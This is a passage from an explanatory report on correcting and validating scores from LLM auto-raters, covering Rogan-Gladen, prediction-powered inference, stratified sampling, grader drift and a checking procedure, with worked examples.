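a = x × J + 1 − specificity

where J is Youden's J. Solving for x gives the correction:

x = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50.

The correction removes the bias by replacing 0% and 100% as the ends of the scale with the scores the auto-rater would give to a model that was always wrong and one that was always right. For this auto-rater, those scores are 30% and 90%. A model that scores 60% is halfway between them, so it is right half of the time.

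Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to auto-raters and add an interval that covers three sources of chance: the automatic score, the estimated specificity and the estimated sensitivity. If n is the number of answers with only an automatic grade, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set, then

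variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00012, 0.00053 and 0.00023. Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0024, so the 95% interval is 0.50 ± 0.10. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so grading a million more answers automatically would narrow the interval only to ± 0.09. Lee and colleagues recommend adjusting the interval for small calibration sets by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each row of the calibration table and shifting the centre slightly. In this example, the adjusted interval is almost the same, 0.40 to 0.60.

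In simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, this interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, whatever the true score was. The usual interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of mistake cancel. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the intervals for six chatbots' win rates were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

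A team can sometimes narrow the interval by choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to include in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each first, then setting

m₀ / m₁ = (1/a − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

If the automatic score were 0.40 instead of 0.60, this rule would call for about 144 incorrect and 56 correct answers, and the half-width would fall from 0.13 to 0.11.

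The method also works for scales with more than two grades. The team then estimates how often the auto-rater mistakes each grade for each of the others. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, the auto-rater gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when only 250 deserved it. The correction lowered the estimate to 265. But a six-grade scale needs more human labels than a two-grade scale because it has many more error rates to estimate.

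### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the auto-rater's average error directly and subtracts it:

estimate = automatic average on the large sample + average of (human grade − automatic grade) on the calibration set

In the calibration set, people passed 50% of the answers and the auto-rater passed 60%, so the average difference is −0.10. The estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If the calibration set is a random sample of the same kind of answers, the auto-rater should on average be too generous by the same amount in both samples, so the error cancels. The team doesn't need to know why the auto-rater errs. The method also works when the grades are scores from 1 to 10.

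With N automatically graded answers and n labelled ones, the variance is

variance = Var(automatic) / N + Var(human − automatic) / n

which is 0.24/2,000 + 0.19/200 = 0.0011, for a half-width of 0.064. If the auto-rater is poor, the differences between human and automatic grades can vary more than the human grades themselves. PPI then does worse than averaging the human labels and ignoring the auto-rater.

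A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by deciding how much weight to give the auto-rater:

estimate = human average + λ × (automatic average on the large sample − automatic average on the calibration set)

The term in brackets measures whether the calibration set happened to contain unusually good or bad answers. If the auto-rater passes 63% of the large sample but only 60% of the calibration set, the labelled answers were probably slightly worse than usual, so the human average should rise a little. With random sampling, the bracket averages zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. A λ of 0 uses the human labels alone, and a λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The value with the lowest variance is

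λ = Cov(human, automatic) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(automatic))

In the example, this is 0.15 / (1.1 × 0.24) = 0.57. The half-width falls to 0.056.

### Why a correction can be worse than ignoring the auto-rater

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction can be written in the same form as PPI++. In that form, its λ is 1/J, or 1.67 in the example. The last column of the table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without an auto-rater.

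| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% half-width | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw automatic score | – | 0.60 | 0.021 | – |
| 200 human labels alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.069 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 303 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.50 | 0.064 | 234 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.096 | 103 |

The raw score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true score. The Rogan-Gladen correction removes the bias, but its estimate is only about as precise as an average of 103 human labels. A team with 200 human labels would get a more precise estimate by averaging them without using the auto-rater.

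The reason is that Rogan-Gladen multiplies chance differences between the two samples. If the auto-rater passes 3 points more of the large sample than of the calibration set, Rogan-Gladen raises the estimate by 5 points and PPI++ raises it by 1.7. Rogan-Gladen also ignores the useful fact that people passed half of a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen. The paper also uses a different branch of statistics to derive an estimator that is equivalent to PPI++ for pass/fail grades.

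The Rogan-Gladen correction can beat the human labels alone when the auto-rater is accurate enough. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%. Just above that threshold, the correction helps only when the true score is close to 50%. At 90%, it helps for true scores between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven auto-raters they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

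To estimate the score in the example to within 5 points, a team would need about 384 human labels without an auto-rater. If it had unlimited automatic grades, it would need about 240 human labels with PPI++ or 640 with Rogan-Gladen.

### When the calibration set comes from somewhere else

PPI++ loses its advantage when the calibration set isn't a random sample of the answers being tested. Suppose the team reuses 200 labels from an earlier version of its product that answered correctly 75% of the time. The auto-rater still has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 60% of the new answers.

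Of the old answers, 75% were good, and the auto-rater also passed 75% because its two kinds of mistake cancel at that rate. The average error PPI corrects for is therefore zero, and the new score stays at 0.60. PPI++ gives about 0.67, and the old labels alone give 0.75. Only Rogan-Gladen recovers the true score of 0.50, because it uses the auto-rater's separate error rates for good and bad answers, which haven't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set.

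However, the automatic grader's error rates may change as the product's answers get better or longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. This works only if the team knows which features matter and has enough labels in each group.

PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can label a fresh random sample. Teams that have to rely on older labels can use Rogan-Gladen, but they should still check a few new answers to see whether the error rates have changed.

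### One set of labels for two models

Fiedler shows that reusing labels across models can go badly wrong. Reuse is most tempting when a team compares models, because one calibration set could then serve them all. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. The calibration set was a random third of the questions, labeled from the answer key instead of by humans.

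On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the grader, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw automatic scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for both models | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

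With shared labels, the correction put Gemma 3 far behind, and its interval left no apparent doubt. The cause was a difference in how the grader treated the two models. Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Shared calibration could not repair this, because the specificity terms cancel when we subtract one corrected score from the other:

corrected gap = raw gap / J

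Dividing the raw gap by a positive J widens it, so if the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, the shared correction keeps that model ahead by a wider margin.

PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and got the direction right. But it overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Mistral Large's J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so PPI++ relied mainly on the labels, and the labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma. Labelling twice as many questions for Rogan-Gladen avoided the confident error but left an interval too wide to be useful.

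Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between the models, with its confidence interval. A low J makes every correction less reliable. In biology, the difference was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), which was clear evidence against sharing labels.

A shared correction can be wrong even when it passes these checks. On maths questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warnings rather than pass/fail tests.

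A small difference in J can also hide differences in sensitivity and specificity that offset each other. If an auto-rater has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and the reverse on another, J is 0.6 for both. But if the second model's true score is 50%, correcting its automatic score with the first model's rates would give 17%. In Fiedler's engineering questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Teams should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This requires labels for both models, so it gives up much of the labelling that a shared correction would save.

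### Comparing two systems directly

If people grade both systems' answers to the same questions, PPI++ can estimate the difference between the systems in one step. It uses the differences in human grades on a few questions to correct the differences in automatic grades on many. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on six sets of machine translations with human scores. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with only automatic scores.

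With GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, the intervals from automatic scores alone were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between the two systems only about 30% of the time. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. The variance of the PPI++ estimate was 11% to 167% higher, depending on the dataset, when each system had its own inputs than when both had the same ones.

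The share of human labels that a metric saves is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. At a squared correlation of 0.4, a team can reach the same precision with about 40% fewer labels. Even a metric that tends to score the worse system higher can save labels if it does so consistently, because PPI++ can give it a negative weight.

The usual PPI++ interval can be unreliable when the calibration set is very small, because it assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed and treats λ as known, even though λ is estimated from the same few labels. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with few labels, the standard test found nonexistent differences more than 5% of the time, its nominal error rate. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance could produce, was more reliable but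 less likely to detect real differences.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels automatic grades can replace. The limit applies when an auto-rater agrees with ground truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model it grades answers correctly. In that case, an unbiased method that combines human labels with automatic grades can do no better than twice as many human labels would alone, however many automatic grades it uses. The automatic grades can therefore replace at most half of the human labels.

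The proof depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and automatic grades. With unlimited automatic grades, the variance of PPI++ is

variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance of the human labels alone

so each label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels. In the earlier example, ρ² is 0.375, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than 320. Dorner and colleagues use a standard lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimates, the Cramér-Rao bound, to show that no other unbiased method can beat PPI++ if it sees only the pass/fail grades and people label a random sample.

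It remains to show that ρ² cannot exceed one half. Take a model that gets 90 of 100 answers right, and an auto-rater that agrees with people at most 90% of the time, so it makes at least 10 mistakes. If it catches 6 of the 10 wrong answers, it misses 4, so it must also have failed at least 6 correct answers. The same holds for any number it catches, so at most half of its fails are justified. For an auto-rater with a J above zero, it can be shown that

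ρ² ≤ share of its fails that are justified × share of wrong answers it catches

The first share is at most one half and the second is at most one, so ρ² is at most one half and each label is worth at most two.

For the same reason, auto-raters save few human labels when failures are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful answers in a million, fewer than one flag in twenty was correct, so ρ² is about 0.04 despite 98% agreement. With PPI++, 1,000 random human labels would give the same precision as about 1,040 without it.

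High agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee that an auto-rater will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a program passes 90% of its answers at random. The program agrees with people 82% of the time, and its score is right on average. But its grades don't help show which answers are right, and a team would need human labels to learn that its score is unbiased.

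Dorner and colleagues measured how much auto-raters could reduce the need for human grades on real data. On MMLU, where each grader compared models' answers with its own, the best possible gain was below a factor of two, and often far below it, except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the grader on MT-Bench, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. In most of these comparisons the grader was not clearly weaker than the model, so the theorem did not require the gains to be small, but they were small anyway. Earlier studies of PPI had also rarely found gains above 50%.

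Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate.

Halving the number of expert labels is valuable when an expert's time costs hundreds of dollars an hour. But a team that needs 1,000 labels without an auto-rater will still need at least 500 with one. Larger savings require an auto-rater that makes far fewer mistakes than the model being evaluated. If it makes one fifth as many, the minimum falls from 500 labels to 100.

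There are several ways to get there:

- **Easier checking.** The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, for example because the auto-rater has a reference answer or a source document.
- **Specialised graders.** A team with plenty of training data for one narrow task may be able to train a grader that outperforms the model on that task.
- **Weaker models.** Many products use small, cheap models, and a leading model can grade these with fewer mistakes than they make.
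- **Stratified sampling.** The proof assumes that people label a random sample. Dividing the answers into groups first can save more, although Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely more than doubled the value of labels for the strongest models.

### Splitting the answers into groups

An auto-rater may be reliable on one kind of question and poor on another. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a question about the capital of France with one about the best way to cook a hamburger. Their method divides the questions into groups, or strata, in advance, applies PPI++ with a separate λ in each group, and combines the results, weighted by group size. They prove that for an average score, their method's large-sample variance is never higher than that of ordinary PPI++.

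Suppose half of the questions are factual and half are open-ended, and the model gives good answers to half of each. The auto-rater has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on factual questions but only 55% on open-ended ones. With unlimited automatic grades, 200 human labels are worth:

| Method | Factual labels | Open-ended labels | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ on all questions together | about 100 | about 100 | 267 |
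| Stratified PPI++ | 100 | 100 | 339 |
| Stratified PPI++, best allocation | 61 | 139 | 391 |

The first gain comes from trusting the auto-rater only where it is reliable. The second comes from having people spend more of their time on the questions the auto-rater can't grade. The actual gain will be smaller, because a team doesn't know these error rates in advance and has to estimate them from early labels or from the auto-rater's confidence.

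Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimate a separate score for each group of questions, such as each difficulty level in a maths test. They combine several signals, including an auto-rater's scores, comparisons with other models and the model's own confidence, and let the weight of each signal vary between groups. Across eight benchmarks, they report efficiency gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times. By their formula, a gain of 11 times requires signals that explain at least 91% of the variation in correctness. Gains this large are most likely on questions that the grader can answer much better than the model being graded, so a team should not expect them when it grades the strongest models.

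### Using what is already known about the grader

When labels are very scarce, outside information about the auto-rater can help. Bayesian versions of PPI start with a prior, which describes the errors that are plausible, and update it with the new labels. Fisch and colleagues note that these methods take more computation and give a different kind of guarantee, because their intervals depend partly on the prior. A team might base its prior on results from an earlier product, but a misleading prior could make estimates from a small sample less accurate.

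*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a related method that uses no outside information. The method estimates the model's failure rate and the auto-rater's two error rates together, choosing the values that best fit all the human and automatic grades. It also keeps each error rate within a range calculated from the human labels. This rules out implausible estimates when labels are few, but adds a small bias.

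In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method lowered the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped answers by the auto-rater's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels. As the number of labels grows, the method's bias can eventually outweigh its reduction in noise, making an unbiased method better. When failures are rare, a wrong range for false alarms does more harm than a wrong range for missed failures, because nearly all answers are harmless.

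Sometimes a team only needs to decide whether a model meets a fixed standard, such as a failure rate below 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a statistical test for this from the auto-rater's estimated error rates. The test's limit on the risk of a wrong decision holds for finite samples, whereas the guarantees of PPI++ are approximate when samples are small.

### Choosing which answers people label

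Human grades are most useful on answers that the auto-rater is likely to get wrong. One method therefore makes people more likely to review an answer when the auto-rater is less confident. Suppose people review a random half of the uncertain answers and a random tenth of the confident ones. Each human grade on an uncertain answer then counts twice, and each one on a confident answer counts ten times. Without these weights, the uncertain answers would count too much and the estimate would be biased.

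The same idea can greatly improve estimates of rare failures. In the example with 1,000 harmful answers in a million, the auto-rater flagged 20,930 answers, including 950 of the harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain one harmful answer on average. If people instead labelled 500 randomly chosen flagged answers and 500 randomly chosen unflagged ones, they would find about 23 harmful answers, and their estimate would have the same variance as one from about 7,400 answers sampled at random from the full million.

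The 500 unflagged answers would almost certainly include none of the 50 harmful answers that the auto-rater missed. Finding no harmful answers among those 500 also can't rule out nearly 6,000 missed ones among the 979,070 answers that were not flagged. A team can therefore measure the harm its auto-rater catches with fairly few labels, but it needs far more to show that the auto-rater misses little.

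Carefully choosing items for human review can also help a team estimate how closely the auto-rater agrees with people. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing those items. The best made the estimate up to 41% more precise than random sampling did. They also derived a bound on how many human labels the estimate needs, so a team can plan how many to collect before grading starts.

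Some scores need a different form of correction because people grade smaller units than the score describes. For example, a search engine's precision is the share of its top results for each query that are relevant, but people judge one document at a time. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to such scores and tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

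## How are auto-raters checked before they are relied on?

A statistical correction works only if the human labels are right and the auto-rater grades new answers the same way it graded the calibration set. Teams therefore have to check an auto-rater on their own task before relying on it, and again whenever the auto-rater, the questions or the answers change.

### What published validations tested

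*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports one of the more thorough checks. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already scored independently.

The most lenient model scored the same ENEM essays 219 points higher than the most severe one, even though the models' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation is the usual measure, but it doesn't measure differences in severity, since it stays the same when a grader adds 200 points to every essay. On the English essays, the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people's averages differed by about 1%.

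Grading each essay again made the scores steadier but not much more accurate. Two calls were enough for a consistent score, but on three of the four English essay sets that score was still further from the human standard than a second trained person's score. Calibrating each model against 30 to 100 human-scored essays helped far more. In the worst case, it cut the share of essays wrongly placed below a pass mark from 56% to 10%, though it could not fix a model's disagreements with people about individual essays. The human scores for ENEM are uncertain because they come from practice websites that don't record who graded each essay.

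RAND, an American research institute, tested auto-raters that apply rubrics to open-ended answers. Their normalised mean absolute error, the average gap from expert grades as a share of the scale, ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points. The best single grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and cost several orders of magnitude less, but matching non-experts is a fairly low standard for expert material. Absolute error also doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or merely erratic, so a team can't use it to tell how far off the average score will be.

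Sometimes a check is weak because many of the reference labels come from another auto-rater. Wahi compared an auto-rater's scores for 54 software directories with reference scores. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores had scored the other 39.

Wahi's contract-review tests used human decisions, but the program that loaded them reversed some. An automatic prompt tuner then deleted correct compliance rules to match a corrupted label. Another check counted the words shared between the passage a model had flagged and the reviewer's passage, and it marked correct extracts as wrong when they left out standard legal wording. Reading a few dozen disagreements by hand would probably have exposed both faults, whereas with an agreement rate alone they would have looked like model errors.

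### What official and developer guidance asks for

In October 2026, Google published a method for auditing auto-raters, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It has three parts:

- Grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- Compare the verdicts with experts' decisions, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
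- Use several graders, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models on the same output.

Repeated grading can reveal random error but not bias, and consistent verdicts can make a grader look more careful than it is. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that auto-raters could repeatedly return the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. On instructions that require counting, such as a word limit, the reasoning was stable as little as 19% of the time. The paper recommends using a program to check anything a program can verify.

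Google also suggests that agreement between models can help a team spot a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. This is the least convincing part of the method, because graders make many of the same mistakes and can agree on a wrong verdict.

Governments have begun to publish similar advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice agreed among ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST, the American standards agency, opened for comment in January. The network asks evaluators to validate automatic grades against human judgments on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to improve the grades.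 It also asks them to keep logs from both the grader and the model under test. However, it sets no minimum sample size or required accuracy, so an evaluator could follow the advice while using a poor grader and only 20 human labels to check it.

The network also advises using the same rubric and grader for every model, so that differences in scores reflect the outputs and not the grading. This is sensible but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, the same grader missed far more of one model's correct solutions than of another's.

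Graders that search the logs of AI agents need the same checks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide written partly by researchers at the British and American government AI institutes, advises combining such graders with human oversight. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends testing them against human labels on held-out logs and reporting precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). The grader also needs the agent's full instructions, because deleting a database could be a serious error or exactly what the user asked for.

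### A statistical model of the grader

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute proposed a way to compare models and check the grader in the same analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use generalised linear models, which predict a grade from a weighted sum of features. For pass/fail grades, a simple version would be

log-odds of a pass = baseline + model effect + grader effect + extra effect for this grader on this model

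where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. Suppose experts and an auto-rater grade the same answers from two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 60% | 60% |
| Auto-rater passes | 70% | 85% |
| Difference in log-odds | +0.44 | +1.33 |

The experts consider the models equally good, so the model effect is zero. The auto-rater's general leniency, measured on model A, is 0.44. The remaining 0.89 on model B is the extra effect, which would suggest self-preference if model B came from the grader's own family. A team can add terms for other features, such as length.

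The analysis is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect, with their probabilities. As the UK AI Security Institute explains, this lets researchers use a grader while they are still assessing its quality. Human grades are still needed, because without the experts' row researchers could not tell whether the auto-rater favours model B or model B is better.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool that makes reliability tests easy to configure and repeat.

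### When a new version replaces the grader

Teams often switch to a newer version of their grader and keep the same prompt and pass mark. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested how this affects scores by having old and new versions of three open models grade 348 research proposals. The proposals were derived from machine-learning conference papers and had flaws that reviewers had verified.

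| New version | Change in average score | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 1.88, rising to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 1.00, rising to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 0.73, falling to 0.24 | 59% |

The first two columns of results are in standard deviations of the scores. The last column is the share of the selected proposals (the top 30%) that changed. Some of this turnover would probably occur even if the same version graded the proposals twice.

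The new Qwen and Gemma versions were better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, but mixing old and new scores would still have made comparisons unfair. The new Mistral version was close to useless on this task. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% depended mostly on how ties were broken.

The Mistral model's written output would not have revealed the problem. It gave a specific explanation for each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it still found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when it had to convert its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores, and it still distinguished good work from bad on 48 code-review items. A grader can therefore pass a general benchmark and fail on one task with one prompt.

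Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If every score has shifted by a similar amount, a team can convert old scores to the new scale. If items have changed rank, the team has to regrade the old ones, because two proposals with the same old score may now deserve different scores. If nearly everything gets the same score, the team should not use the new version of the grader. They found that about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of items could show which case applies. They set the thresholds for this test after seeing some of their data, but the test then gave the matching diagnosis for two more pairs of models.

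All five version changes in the essay study also shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched versions between two years could have reported a steep decline in writing even if its pupils wrote equally well in both. Calibrating both versions against human-scored essays reduced that false decline to 0.1 points.

### Has the product changed, or the grader?

When scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the grader has become stricter. A team can tell which by regrading a fixed set of old answers. If the old answers' scores fall too, the grader has changed. In the essay study, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

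Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a team tests for drift every week at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 weeks is about 92%, assuming the tests are independent. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops an "anytime-valid" method, whose limit on false alarms holds however often the team checks. The study simulated drift by switching to a smaller grader and, separately, by telling the original grader to be stricter, which lowered its scores on unchanged answers.

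### What pinning a version secures

Pinning a model means requesting one exact version instead of whichever the provider currently recommends. This prevents a planned upgrade from changing the scores unnoticed, but three other risks remain.

A provider may withdraw a model version. In the essay study, Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. The software around the model can also change. Some version names are only aliases that a provider can point to a different model, and the international network warns that compression or configuration changes can degrade a model even when its name stays the same. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that metrics from exactly the same test changed by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next. A team has the most control when it runs an open model on its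 own machines and also pins the software.

Even a stable grader has to assess newer answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well fine-tuned graders do this. They trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to choose the correct answer from a pair. They trained one set of graders on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a collection of hard maths problems, and another set on answers from stronger, mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. They counted a verdict as right only if the grader chose the correct answer whichever of the two came first.

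| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grader trained on older answers: newer answers instead of older ones | −0.9 to −6.2 points |
| Newer answers: grader trained on newer answers instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 points |
| Older answers: grader trained on newer answers instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 points |
| New questions instead of questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 points |

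The second row is better evidence that the graders had become outdated, since both graders assessed the same newer answers and the one trained on them always did better. The first row is less conclusive because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining did little harm to performance on older answers. Updating the old grader instead of starting again, which was tried with one training method, gave nearly all of the benefit for two of the three models.

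New questions often caused larger losses than new answers, so a grader validated on algebra may not work on geometry. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025 and did not measure how long a grader stays reliable. It tested only fine-tuned graders, and a prompted model might have smaller losses.

### Passing uncertain grades to someone else

A team can accept an auto-rater's verdict when the grader's confidence is at least some threshold t, and otherwise pass the item to a stronger grader or a person.

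The calibration set shows where to put the threshold t. Suppose a team has labelled 1,000 random items and wants no more than 5% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong:

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | about 3% |
| 0.90 | 550 | 14 | 2.5% | about 4% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 40 | 5.3% | about 7% |
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | about 14% |

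The last column gives the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. The team starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it until this limit exceeds 5%. It then uses the last threshold that passed, 0.90, and escalates 45% of the items. If the team fixed the list of thresholds in advance and new items resemble the calibration set, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%.

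That guarantee covers the average error rate across accepted verdicts, which may not be the error rate that matters. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a grader that confidently passes everything has an error rate of 0.1% but misses every harmful answer. A safety team needs a separate limit on the share of harmful answers missed, and it has to label enough harmful answers to estimate that share.

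Escalation also misses every error the grader makes with high confidence. At the rates in the table, a million answers would leave about 14,000 wrong verdicts unreviewed. Escalation would catch many of the verdicts changed by misleading cues, because most cues mainly affect verdicts the grader was already unsure about. But an emotional tone can also overturn confident verdicts, and Lukassen and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary answers did not protect typed decision models from bias. A threshold chosen on calm answers may therefore not work for angry ones.

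A stronger grader can't correct mistakes in items it never receives, and it may repeat the mistakes in those it does, as language models did with most of Jev's confident errors. People can check for both problems by reviewing a random sample of the accepted verdicts as well as the escalated items. If they find no mistakes in 300 accepted verdicts, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but many mistakes would mean the threshold for accepting verdicts no longer works.

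### A procedure for checking a grader

Each of these steps catches a failure that the others can miss.

1. **Define the ground truth.** Write down who decides what counts as correct and how they settle disagreements, and let them mark more than one grade as acceptable. Compare some stored labels with the originals. This catches a grader that agrees with the wrong standard, or with corrupted labels.

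2. **Label a random sample for each model.** People should grade without seeing the auto-rater's verdicts, and the questions should resemble those in use. Separate samples reveal a grader that is more lenient with one model than with another.

3. **Estimate sensitivity, specificity and J for each model.** This exposes a grader that looks accurate only because most answers are good. It takes enough bad answers, though. If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 labels include only about ten wrong answers, and an estimated specificity of 70% could be off by 28 points. In Fiedler's tests, Gemma 4 31B had similar J values for the two models it graded on maths, 0.64 and 0.67, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology.

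4. **Run perturbation tests.** Change the order, length, formatting and tone of some answers, and repeat the original prompts to measure chance. This finds biases that the labelled sample is too small or too uniform to reveal.

5. **Correct the score.** Use PPI++ if the labels are a fresh random sample of the answers under test. This removes the average error that remains after the grader's design has improved, including errors nobody has explained.

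6. **Report the interval.** Give the raw and corrected scores, the number and source of the human labels, and the error rates for each model. Include the grader's exact version, provider, prompt and settings, and the share of verdicts that the program could not read. The interval prevents readers from mistaking a million automatic grades for a million independent facts, and the other details let someone repeat the test.

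7. **Recheck on a schedule.** Grade a fixed set of answers again every month, say, and after any change to the grader or its prompt. This catches drift in the grader. The fixed set can't show whether the grader copes with new kinds of answer, so people also have to label some recent ones.

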